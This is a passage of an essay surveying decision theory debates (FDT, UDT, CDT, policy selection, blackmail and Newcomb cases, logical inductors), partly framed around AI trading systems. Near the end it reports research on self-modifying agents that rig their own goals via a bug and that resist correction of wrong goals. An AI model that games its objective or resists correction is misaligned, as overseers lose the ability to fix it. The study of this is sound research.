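Dai agrees that the agent would have wanted to bind herself, but answers that she did not. Given that and her values, she can say that taking Right is rational, and Dai does not know how to refute her without showing that such values are mistaken. The commenter accepts this and suggests that she could still adopt UDT from now on, counting only copies who had failed to bind themselves and had then seen the bomb. Under UDT, she would then take Right. Dai replies that she would be exchanging her ordinary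 selfishness for something more alien, and might reasonably want to think about it for much longer.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the missing commitment does not matter, because if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. This is persuasive in Newcomb's problem, where a person who acts as though she had bound herself to take one box usually finds a million dollars in it. It is less persuasive after Omega's coin has landed tails. A person who pays the $100 learns that she would have won $10,000 on heads, while a person who refuses keeps her $100 and learns that she would not have won.

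One way to answer Dai is to make the commitment now, before any such case arises. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* invites readers to commit to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. That commitment covers games they have never heard of, so it would apply to Omega's request even though nobody could have planned for it. In the post's example, a person who has made this commitment then sees the bomb. She weeps and reaches for Right, but finds that she cannot betray her past self, so she takes Left and dies.

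On this account, she is keeping a commitment, not making a mistake about which box is better for her. The post allows that the act itself may count as irrational under decision theory. It favors calling such acts rational, but offers this description to people who find that absurd. Whether a human being could keep a commitment with such consequences is an empirical question, as the post says. And the account gives someone who never made the commitment no reason to take Left, which was Dai's point.

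### Reasons from branches that did not happen

The two sides can agree about nearly everything in these cases. MacAskill can accept that taking Left is the better policy by the prior, and that binding oneself to it in advance would have been worthwhile. Demski can accept that the box contains a bomb and that whoever takes it will burn. They disagree about whether a branch that the agent knows is not actual can give her a reason to act. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* summarizes the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". For MacAskill, the $100 she would have saved if the predictor had been right has no weight once she has read the note, because she is not in that situation. An agent that selects policies still gives that situation the weight it had in the prior.

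Some defenders explain the weight they give to unseen branches as concern for other versions of oneself. The MIRI commenter, for instance, speaks of transferring utility from one world to another. This makes sense if the other versions exist, but in Nesov's game practically none of them do, and nothing in Bomb suggests that your death would help anyone else. An agent might care about what would have happened to her, but then the advice would apply only to agents with that unusual concern. A defender who recommends that everyone pay has to say that an unseen branch can matter even though nobody is in it.

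Ignoring unseen branches completely also leaves an agent poorer in a symmetrical version of Nesov's game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 either way, while someone who never pays gets nothing. The payer ends up richer in the actual world, so she has reason to pay even if she cares only about what actually happens.

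Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't clearly rule out paying in the symmetrical game, because you may be unsure what you would have done if the coin had landed the other way. A follower of EDT could treat her own payment as evidence about that, so a critic can recommend paying without accepting that the unseen branch has any value in itself. This reasoning doesn't support paying in Nesov's original game, because once the coin has landed tails, Omega will give you nothing whatever you would have done on heads.

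## Judging acts, agents or rules

Someone can think that a blackmail victim should pay while accepting that people who refuse do better. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog grants that agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem are better off on average, but argues that decision theories are about which choices are rational, "not about what kind of agent you want to be." On this view, policy selection may be good advice for someone designing an agent or forming a habit, but it doesn't determine what is rational for a person holding the blackmailer's letter.

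Philosophers were arguing about much the same thing decades earlier, mostly using examples about promises and intentions.

### Plans worth adopting

In the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a billionaire pays you a million dollars for intending at midnight to drink a toxin the next day. Kavka thought you would have trouble earning the money. You know you will have no reason to drink by the next day, and you can't simply decide to intend something you expect to have no reason to do.

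Gauthier's view of promises suggests a way to earn the million dollars in the toxin puzzle. In his example, a retiring farmer should keep an assurance if keeping it leaves him better off than never having given it. If the same condition applies to plans in general, you should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than nothing. If you reason this way, you expect to have a reason to drink, so you can form the intention to do so.

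Gauthier's condition often agrees with policy selection, but not always.

| Case | Result of keeping to the plan | Result if she had never had the plan | Gauthier's condition | Policy selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin puzzle, next day | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Nothing | Drink | Drink |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker, in the city | Alive and $1,000 poorer | Probably dead | Pay | Pay |
| Nesov's coin, after tails | Loses $100 | Loses nothing | Refuse | Pay |
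| Mechanical Blackmail, after a mistaken letter | Loses $1,000,000 | Loses $1,000 | Pay | Refuse |

Gauthier's condition depends on how the plan has turned out on this occasion, whereas policy selection averages over all the ways it might have turned out. His view is easier to accept because no one has to keep to a plan that has left her worse off. But it gives no protection against blackmail, because a victim who drops her plan to refuse as soon as a letter arrives will pay, and a blackmailer who can predict this will send the letter.

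Edward McClennen defended a stricter view, called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what she chooses on any given occasion. If so, having made a plan yesterday does not by itself affect what she chooses today. An agent who knows this about herself must either make only plans that she will still want to carry out or give something up to bind herself. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, so she doesn't have to give anything up to bind herself.

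Unlike those two views, Meacham's rule covers a victim who has never thought about blackmail before she opens the letter, because it doesn't require a prior commitment.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the classic reply to all such views. Parfit argues that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally, but that the resulting acts are still irrational. In his example, a man is right to take a drug that makes him irrational so that a robber's threats won't work on him, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. By the same reasoning, a person may be right to become disposed to refuse blackmail and still be wrong to refuse when blackmailed.

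Parfit's description fits the man with the drug well because he sensibly takes the drug and then acts irrationally under its influence. It fits less well if the blackmailer predicts how the victim will reason, since the victim may never have taken a drug, made a resolution or done anything else to become a person who refuses. Parfit can still say that she has a useful disposition. But all she ever does about blackmail is refuse it, which he calls irrational, and usually she doesn't even have to refuse, because the blackmailer predicts that she would and makes no threat.

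### The argument from success

People who take one box, or who refuse blackmail, tend to end up with more money. If a decision theory is supposed to help people get what they want, this seems to count in favour of theories that recommend those choices. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper put the challenge to causal theorists this way, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

Causal theorists answered that a predictor who rewards irrational people will make irrational people rich. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows that causal theorists can consistently ignore the money but gives nobody else a reason to ignore it. An evidentialist will say that an act is rational if a predictor reliably rewards it in advance and the reward is large enough.

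Causal theorists can also ask the same question of evidentialists, who lose money in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and when they bet on the Red Sox. Meacham suggests that either wealth is no evidence of which theory is right, or both theories are flawed, as supporters of policy selection conclude.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever action comes first in the alphabet. It does badly almost everywhere, but its followers would get rich if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. A causal theorist might say that Newcomb's problem is the same kind of trick, and that we should learn no more from it than from this case.

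Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we already know alphabetical decision theory is bad, because it gives bad advice in ordinary problems. That makes "the predictor rewards irrationality" a good explanation of its success in this one. But a causal theorist who uses the same explanation against a new theory with no such record is assuming what they need to prove. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the alphabetical predictor rewards people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor rewards them only for what they decide, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

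This is the idea behind Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT does best in fair problems. But MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that they admit in a footnote that they cannot define this class. He thinks it is a weak argument to say that a theory does best in a class that nobody can define.

A case from Schwarz, which Bentham's Bulldog uses against FDT, shows why the definition matters. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the man also follows FDT, he reasons that if it advised against having children, his father would probably not have had him. He therefore has children and is miserable. A man with the same father who follows CDT has no children and is happy.

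Yudkowsky and Soares could call this unfair, because two men who both decide against children would not be in the same position. Only the one who follows FDT shares his reasoning with the father on whom his existence depends. The case would be more even if every father followed the same theory as his son. Followers of CDT would then mostly not exist, which by assumption is worse than existing miserably. So FDT loses in the original case and wins in the revised one. Anyone who uses the argument from success has to say why the revised case is the better test, which is hard without a definition of fairness.

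MacAskill has a deeper objection, which a definition would not remove. Defenders of each theory claim that it maximises expected utility, but they disagree about how to calculate it. A causal theorist thinks that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, so the claim that FDT gets more already assumes a particular calculation. Demski answers that the relevant measure is expected utility by the prior for the problem. This measure makes the claim precise and, for policy selection, provable. But MacAskill can still ask why anyone should accept that measure, so success alone doesn't settle the dispute.

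In the first half of 2026, Bentham's Bulldog repeated this objection in a longer essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, and added that by some measures EDT does best. In the smoking lesion problem, for instance, followers of EDT smoke less and so supposedly have better health on average.

That example works only if people's decision theories are connected with the lesion. Suppose half the followers of each theory have the lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the lesion causes a fatal cancer in 99% of the people who have it, and 1% of everyone else also gets the cancer. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 and smoking is worth $1,000. Half the followers of each theory survive, so followers of EDT, who don't smoke, average $500,000, while followers of CDT and FDT, who smoke, average $501,000. Not smoking is a sign of good health only in a population where people with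 the lesion smoke more than others, but followers of EDT all refrain whether they have it or not.

### The Binding Principle

One can also resist the argument from success by blaming the agent's circumstances for the bad outcome. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne did this in 2004 when they discussed Satan's Apple, in which Eve accepts every piece of the apple and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had taken none.

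Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't think Eve reasons badly, since she would stop in time if she could bind herself. They conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham generalizes this into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against the theory.

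The principle would let standard theories avoid bad results in several cases. One is a variation on a story about Death, whose appointment book lists where he will meet each person. A man knows that Death has used a very reliable prediction to write down either Damascus or Aleppo. The man is in the desert between them, an hour from each, and jackals will eat him if he is still there at nightfall in five hours. If he follows CDT, he sets out for one city, becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, and turns back towards the other. He does this for four hours, tired and thirsty, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight to it.

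The principle also changes the argument from success. Followers of EDT would bind themselves before they saw into the transparent boxes or heard the prediction about their bet on the Red Sox, so the principle excuses their losses in those cases. It doesn't excuse the losses of CDT's followers in Newcomb's original problem if the predictor made her prediction before they were born, because they would see no point in binding themselves.

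The Binding Principle also treats the two blackmail cases differently. It excuses followers of CDT for paying in Mechanical Blackmail, because they would willingly bind themselves to refuse before a blackmailer assessed them. In Retro Blackmail, the system could install a patch that would bind it, but declines. Even someone who accepts the principle must therefore count Retro Blackmail against CDT or argue that the system was right to decline.

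Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it with an older defence of CDT, on which the man hiding from Death should toss a coin to choose a city. That would give him a 50% chance of surviving, but only if Death can't predict the coin. In the original story Death predicts almost perfectly, and the man has practically no chance. The coin replaces his problem with an easier one, and so does giving Eve a way to bind herself. Meacham adds that it would also be good to be omniscient, but we can't ignore a theory's bad results just because they affect only agents who aren't.

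Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. This doesn't excuse CDT or EDT in Satan's Apple, because Meacham's rule avoids the bad result without binding. It requires Eve to stop where she would have bound herself to stop, and she can do this by refusing the next piece.

Meacham doesn't claim that this settles the matter, because his rule also has odd results. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects that she will start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule recommends going, even though she expects to drink once she is there. Standard decision theory sensibly recommends staying at home. A rule that evaluates whole plans is safe only for agents who can rely on themselves to follow those plans. People often can't, though it may be reasonable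 to assume that a program can.

### Global causal decision theory

MacAskill thinks much of the dispute comes from failing to say whether a theory evaluates acts, characters, rules or ways of making decisions. A way of making decisions can be useful without being the standard of success. In chess, a player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but she will play better if she follows rules of thumb such as not bringing her queen out early. Similarly, a utilitarian may hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and also that people should follow simple rules such as almost never lying, because they will do more good that way.

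CDT and EDT evaluate acts directly. MacAskill finds several standards in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, but the most common is how much utility agents get over their lives if they use FDT. He therefore reads them as looking for the best way of deciding and then judging acts by whether they conform to it. He thinks presenting such a theory as a rival to CDT is odd.

MacAskill also argues that no single theory is the best one to use in every kind of world. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that it depends on what she will face. If followers of FDT were burned at the stake, he would hope that she followed anything else. In the real world, he thinks she should mostly use rough rules of thumb, because nobody's brain could perform the calculations that these theories require.

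Meacham's discussion partly answers the charge of changing the subject. His rule, like Barnett's theory, still specifies an act for the agent to perform now. Meacham considers the complaint that an agent should do what is reasonable given her current beliefs, and replies that it begs the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her current beliefs, the complaint assumes the standard theory. If his rule is correct, the reasonable thing to do is to follow it.

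MacAskill himself proposes applying CDT to everything we might evaluate. On what he calls global expected utility theory, the right act, character or rule is the one that maximises expected utility. If expected utility is causal, this becomes global CDT. On this view, defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the right sort of person to be may be someone who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what she is like and will offer her more chances to cooperate. MacAskill says that similar things are true of blackmail, though he doesn't work through a case.

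In Mechanical Blackmail, the victim will lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. Before the blackmailer has assessed her, a disposition to refuse is the right one to have, because it will probably keep the blackmailer away. If she has that disposition but receives a letter by mistake, the right act according to Global CDT is to pay. Her disposition will still make her refuse, which MacAskill would describe as an irrational act that results from a rational disposition.

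A theory can consistently judge that refusing blackmail is the best disposition and that paying is the best act once the letter arrives, just as an honest person's habits can be good even though they sometimes lead her to tell a harmful truth. But the victim can't satisfy both parts of the theory, because if she would pay on receiving the letter, she doesn't have the disposition to refuse. If she asks what to do, the theory's answer is to pay, which a person with the right disposition would not do.

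Once the letter has arrived, the conflict may also disappear in favor of paying. Global CDT evaluates dispositions by their effects, and the victim's disposition to refuse can no longer prevent this letter. Acting on it will cost her $999,000 more than paying. Each future blackmailer it deters saves her $1,000, so it is worth keeping only if it will deter at least 999 more. Otherwise the right disposition from now on is to pay, and she should adopt it if she can. She is then in the same position as an ordinary follower of CDT, who pays but wishes she had been a refuser.

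For the same reason, global CDT can't protect a system from Retro Blackmail. Elias Schmied makes a related objection in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. Once Omega tells you that its deterministic coin has landed tails, CDT gives no weight to heads, whether it evaluates your act or your whole character. If you never formed a disposition with such games in mind, global CDT gives you no reason to act as if you had.

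MacAskill also mentions a theory closer to policy selection, in which the right rules are those that would produce the best outcome if every agent followed them, and the right act is whatever those rules require. Under this theory, refusing could be the right act for the victim as well as the right disposition. MacAskill prefers global CDT, and any theory that required her to refuse would violate his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs.

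The philosopher Kenny Easwaran takes a position similar to MacAskill's but more favorable to FDT. In a comment on Schmied's post, Easwaran says that CDT and FDT are both right, CDT about which act is rational and FDT about which algorithm is. Easwaran thinks Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm needn't produce the rational act, contrary to what we naturally assume. Easwaran compares this to the conflict between judging an act by its own consequences and judging it by the best rules.

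Someone who has received a blackmail letter could accept Easwaran's view and still have to decide whether to pay. If "rational" applies to acts in one sense and to algorithms in another, then calling her refusal irrational doesn't by itself show that she shouldn't refuse. The view explains why the two sides keep misunderstanding each other, but it doesn't settle which sense she should act on.

### Commitment without rationality

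Bentham's Bulldog has no doubt that the agent should act on the judgement about acts. The 2026 essay's title describes FDT as both "not even wrong" and "also wrong". The first complaint is that nobody has explained how one algorithm's output depends on another's, so the theory has no definite implications. The second is that the implications its supporters claim for it are absurd.

The essay supports the second complaint with a case in which a predictor has put everyone into a deep sleep. He simulates you and wakes you only if he expects that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. His predictions are 99.9% accurate. You have been awake for thirty years, and FDT now tells you to cut off your leg. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, since nothing you do now can change the fact that you were awake for those years.

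The case has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, with thirty years of life in place of the rescue and a leg in place of the $1,000. Unlike Bomb, it doesn't depend on a rare mistake. Almost everyone who wakes up will cut off her leg, and almost everyone who would refuse is still asleep. The predictor also gains nothing from the leg, so cutting it off can't be a way to repay the predictor.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that something like FDT might describe the best dispositions to have, but says that people interested only in how to program an AI shouldn't present their answer as a better decision theory than the ones philosophers hold. On this view, the designers of the stock-trading system can still build one that refuses blackmail. MacAskill doubts that FDT would be the right design even for an AI. He expects the best design to be much messier than any of these theories and to depend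 on the facts of the world and the system's computing power.

Schmied proposes accepting the philosophers' use of the word "rational" while keeping behaviour such as refusing blackmail. Schmied would give the name "commitment theory" to what people on LessWrong, the forum where much of the work on UDT first appeared, call decision theory. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study when we should make our future selves choose irrationally and exactly what we should commit them to. A causal theorist could agree to refuse blackmail without giving up any belief about rationality, since nearly everyone accepts that it is good to commit oneself before the blackmailer makes a prediction.

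A commitment made today comes too late to affect predictions based on what the agent was like yesterday. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been modelling them closely enough to tell whether they would make the commitment. For programs, the new name doesn't solve Retro Blackmail.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of the post, Dai objects to giving up the word "rational". Dai sees rationality as a core part of what we ought to do, along with values or morality, and argues that it makes no sense to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational before we have ruled out a more elegant theory on which we should always do what is rational. Dai also worries that the proposal would win more people over in the short run but leave everyone more confused in the long run.

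Schmied largely agrees, saying in a footnote that the commitment reading ultimately fails because nobody can explain such choices without making metaphysical claims. Schmied offers the reading as a way to start a conversation with people who reject FDT, so that both sides might agree on what to do before arguing about why. Schmied also suggests that rationality could have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments. That would keep the word "rational" but bring back Easwaran's two senses of it and the question of which one to act on.

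The proposal also leaves open what people would be committing to, since Schmied asks readers to commit at once and work out the details later. One commenter wonders whether the commitment includes always demanding $9 in a game where two players have to divide $10. Having made that commitment helps if the other player gives in, but if the other player has accepted the same invitation and also demands $9, both get nothing.

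## Which prior, and how much to ignore

Nora and Ines own shops in the same town, and each wants a policy for dealing with blackmail. They have heard of a man who demands $1,000 and does $3,000 of damage to anyone who refuses. He may be selective, in which case he reads people perfectly and writes only when he expects to profit, or he may be indiscriminate and write to everybody. Nora thinks there is a 20% chance that he is indiscriminate, and Ines thinks there is a 60% chance. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

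If the blackmailer can write only once, paying costs either of them $1,000. Refusing costs nothing if he is selective and $3,000 if he is indiscriminate. The average cost of refusing is therefore $600 by Nora's prior and $1,800 by Ines's, so Nora should refuse and Ines should pay. Neither has miscalculated, and both priors seem reasonable, because most people know very little about how blackmailers choose their victims.

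Now suppose he can write once a month for a year, and carrying out a threat costs him $2,000 in risk of arrest. Nora adopts a policy of always refusing, but the man is indiscriminate. Her first letter proves it, since a selective blackmailer would never have written to her. She keeps refusing anyway, and by the end of the year she has lost $36,000, compared with $12,000 for Ines.

Ines could be the one with the bad prior. If the man is selective, she pays him $12,000 that he would never have asked for if her policy had been to refuse. She also can't find out whether he is selective, because both kinds of blackmailer write to a payer every month.

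### Policies that respond to evidence

An agent that judges everything by its prior can still use what it learns. Nora's year seems to confirm the common worry that such an agent ignores what it learns, and *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* raises the same worry with its sandwich example. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what you taste. Suppose you thought it 70% likely that you would prefer avocado to hummus, and only the sandwich you prefer is worth anything to you. Always eating avocado then works 70% of the time, always eating hummus works 30% of the time, and eating whichever you turn out to prefer always works. So the policy that uses the evidence is best even by the prior.

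Nora could also have used her evidence, for example by refusing the first five letters and paying if any more came. A selective blackmailer would leave her alone, because five refusals would cost him $10,000 and the seven later payments would bring in only $7,000.

| Policy for the year | Loss if he is selective | Loss if he is indiscriminate | Average by Nora's prior | Average by Ines's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
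| Always pay | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Refuse five times, then pay | $0 | $22,000 | $4,400 | $13,200 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $36,000 | $7,200 | $21,600 |

By her own prior, Nora should never have chosen to refuse every letter. Refusing only five would have saved her $14,000.

Yudkowsky gives a general form of this answer in a comment on Soto (2024), *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He describes learning as reacting to new information the way your past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but replies that no rule for choosing in advance which information to act on works for every prior.

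Nora has this problem even with the better policy. After one letter she is certain that the man is indiscriminate, yet she has to refuse four more times, which costs her $8,000 more than paying would. She can't plan to start paying as soon as she is certain, because a selective blackmailer would then accept one refusal, at a cost of $2,000, to collect $11,000 over the rest of the year. Whether holding out for five letters is worthwhile depends on how likely she thought each kind of blackmailer was before the first letter came.

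A prior can also leave out a possibility. A third owner might never have considered that a blackmailer could be indiscriminate. Under her prior, refusing five times and always refusing both cost nothing, so she has no reason to prefer either and may pick the policy that loses $36,000.

In Demski's variant of Nesov's coin game, you should act on your evidence only if Omega's prediction takes it into account. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses. On the toss that counts, Omega asks you for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives you $100 if it lands tails and you would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts what you would have done after seeing those same practice tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. Ten heads in a row would make it 11/12, so you should then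 refuse. But if Omega rewards you according to how often you would pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore the ones you saw and pay, because the coin is fair on average.

### Too little mathematics or too much

An agent can also learn just by thinking. Soto illustrates this by replacing the coin in Nesov's game with the trillionth digit of pi, so that Omega asks for money if the digit is even. Paying is the better policy before the agent calculates the digit, but once the agent finds that the digit is even, it sees only a loss. Demski remarks in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that thinking longer is a kind of updating. Logical updatelessness, which extends updatelessness to mathematics, would therefore require an agent to choose its policy before doing much thinking.

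It is hard to say what prior such an agent should have. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. The trading system's response to the researcher's message is a mathematical fact about its code, so a system with a standard prior is already certain of its own choice and cannot condition on making a different one.

A system whose prior contains almost no mathematics has the opposite problem, because it cannot tell what any policy would lead to. In Retro Blackmail, for example, it has to know a mathematical fact, that its answer will match the researcher's prediction, before it knows what the answer is.

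*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that is unsure which logical theory is true. The attempt fails because the agent needs to be uncertain about what particular programs will output, and it could know an output while still being unsure which axioms hold.

### Choosing early and thinking later

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes a compromise that splits the decision into two stages. It uses a logical inductor (Garrabrant et al., 2016), which works like a betting market in mathematical statements. Simple programs bet on which statements are true, and the price of a statement serves as its probability. Programs that detect patterns make money and move the prices, so the probabilities improve as the market runs, even for statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

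The agent then decides as follows:

1. It runs the market briefly. If it has time for n steps in all, it might use log n of them, or about 14 steps out of a million.
2. It lists some policies. Each is a program that will take the market's later prices as its input and return an action.
3. It uses the early prices to estimate each policy's expected utility, and picks the policy with the highest. On rare occasions it picks one at random instead, so that it finds out what the others lead to.
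4. It runs the market for the full time.
5. It gives the later prices to the chosen policy and does what the policy returns.

The early prices serve as the prior and the later prices as the observations. The idea builds on *Predictable Exploration*, which points out that running an agent's market for less time makes the agent easier for others to predict but less intelligent. With two stages, others can predict the policy, and the agent can still carry it out using everything it learns later.

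The list of policies must not grow too quickly. On a long list, some policies will look better than they are, and the agent will tend to pick those. Demski argues that if the list is short enough, programs in the early market can profit by betting against whichever policies look best, which corrects the estimates.

The procedure gives the answers that supporters of UDT want in several problems. In the game with pi, the agent pays if the digit is too hard to calculate in the early stage. In XOR Blackmail, the early market comes to assign termites the same probability whatever the policy, so the agent refuses to pay when it receives the letter.

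Demski's procedure also works in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing time than the predictor and can work out what she predicted. An agent that used this knowledge directly would treat the contents of the box as settled and take both boxes. In Demski's procedure, the agent picks its policy before it can work out the prediction, but the predictor has time to work out which policy it picked. The agent therefore chooses to take one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever she is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that one, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time.

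In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent gets nothing from the flowers and finds planting them a chore, but it would rather plant them than never exist. It will plant them if it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists. An agent that starts out with sense data or facts about itself may know too much for this to work.

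Demski still calls the procedure "just a dirty trick", mainly because nothing in it determines how long the early stage should last. The prices are nearly arbitrary if the stage is too short, and the agent already knows the digit of pi if it is too long. The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests in a comment that an even shorter run of the market could decide how to use the early one. Soto replies that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much, but leave the first decision to an even less informed market. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can identify the information it should avoid only by thinking about it or by having a lucky prior.

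*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* adds that choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action, yet the agent has to do it with less time and worse information. The early market would at least have to recognise how poor its beliefs were so that it could choose to wait, but logical induction gives practically no guarantee that it would recognise this.

Demski's procedure also seems to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge, however long the early stage lasts. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying where it is. If it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If it crosses because crossing looks best, it is safe. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing yields 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, so crossing really would yield 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if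 such a proof exists, its conclusion is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove the conclusion itself. So the agent proves that crossing yields 0 and stays off a bridge it could have crossed safely. This argument is only a proof sketch. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment, and Demski agreed that it needed more careful checking.

### The cost of the search

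An agent with an ideal prior would still have to search through its policies, and their number is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of observations. Suppose it has two actions and receives a message with 20 yes-or-no details. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible messages, and so 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ policies. That number has 315,653 digits, which is far too many policies for any computer to compare one at a time.

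The agent can skip most of this work if its responses don't affect each other. *Understanding Trust* breaks a policy's expected utility down by observation:

E[U | policy] = Σ P(observation | policy) × E[U | policy, observation]

If the agent's response to one message doesn't affect how likely any message is or what happens after the others, the agent can choose that response separately. It will then choose the same response as if it had updated on the message. If a blackmailer cares only how the agent would respond to three particular messages, and the agent knows which three, the agent needs to compare only the 2³ = 8 combinations of responses to those and can choose the rest individually.

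The count gets worse if the observations include the agent's own thoughts. Demski suggests treating the agent's complete list of probabilities as its observation. A sentence that states the whole list is far longer than any sentence to which the agent has assigned a probability so far, so the agent has no probability for ending up with those beliefs. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a form of logical induction that covers such long sentences, but Demski says it would need further conditions before UDT could use it.

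### Partly updateless agents

An agent can update on some kinds of information and not others. Soto describes an unlimited range of theories between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and calls the choice of what to update on a "free parameter".

An agent that updated on calculations but not on observations would refuse to pay in the game with pi. One of Soto's commenters accepts this, because such games are probably rare. Soto objects that there is no sharp line between calculating and observing. For example, someone who reads a digit of pi off a screen seems to be doing both.

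The approach in *Open-minded updatelessness* would help the owner who had never thought of indiscriminate blackmailers. Once she did think of them, she could ask what probability she should have given them at the start and choose a new policy based on the answer. Other people could sometimes exploit this.

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* suggests that an agent might learn to be updateless. The agent's designers would give up on a fixed prior and aim for a learning process that comes to handle these problems as UDT does. Demski's paper doesn't say how to build such a process.

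Soto also asks which agents would last. A gambler who maximises his expected wealth stakes everything on every favourable bet and almost certainly goes broke, while one who stakes only part of his money tends to survive. An agent that fixes its policy early is also betting heavily on its prior, so agents that update may survive longer. But agents that update may also lose most of what they have to people who exploit them, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

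### Would it rewrite itself?

An agent with a bad prior has no reason, by its own standard, to replace its policy even when its losses mount up. When Nora chose her policy, she could have planned to switch to paying after the first letter, but she would have rejected this plan because it would attract a selective blackmailer. Demski's proof about UDT1.1 generalises the point, since an agent that chooses a whole policy can get the results of any rewriting without rewriting itself.

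*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed something similar for agents in general. If an agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have by then, it will give itself a goal that is always satisfied. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do this and stops trying to win. An agent that foresees the effects of rewriting itself, and judges them by its present goals, makes only harmless changes. The proof assumes that the outside world does not react to the changes, so it does not cover a blackmailer who reads the new code.

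Demski also has a proof for agents that can't predict what they will decide later. It shows that an agent using UDT1, which chooses a single response at a time, would not want to change its later self, under five assumptions:

- Each act of rewriting changes the response to only one observation, and cannot force further rewriting.
- Rewriting is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite when the later self was going to respond that way anyway.
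- The agent knows that its later self will use UDT1, though not what it will choose.
- The agent is certain that the response its later self judges best is also part of the best combination of responses.
- The agent values "whatever response turns out to be best" at least as highly as it would if it knew which response that was.

Suppose the trading system could install a patch today that would make it refuse blackmail tomorrow. By the second assumption, installing the patch is worth the same as pretending to install it today and being certain to refuse tomorrow. That is one combination of an action today and a response tomorrow, so it can't be worth more than the best such combination. The last three assumptions imply that the system already expects its later self to give the response in the best combination, so it gains nothing from the patch.

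Demski calls these results mathematical sketches and admits that the limits on rewriting are severe. The last assumption is also very strong, because it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. This comes close to requiring the prediction that the proof was meant to avoid.

None of these proofs requires the prior to be good. If the assumptions hold, an agent with a bad prior will trust its later self to keep acting on that prior. Everitt and colleagues note a similar danger with goals, since an agent whose designers gave it the wrong goals will resist having them corrected.

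### What learning agents do

An agent might instead find a good policy by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied a common kind of learner that estimates the reward for each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. They proved that if the learner settles on a policy and keeps trying every action, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy selects is the best one given that the agent has that policy.

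In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor estimates how often a learning agent takes one box. If the agent does so with probability p, taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. The agent learns that taking both earns 5 more whatever its policy is, so the only policy it can settle on is always taking both. It then earns 5 a round, though it would earn 10 if it always took one box.

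Learning this way wouldn't protect an agent from blackmail either. Whenever a shop owner receives a demand, paying costs her $2,000 less than refusing. If she learned by comparing the results of the two actions, she would learn to pay, even though her payments keep the demands coming.

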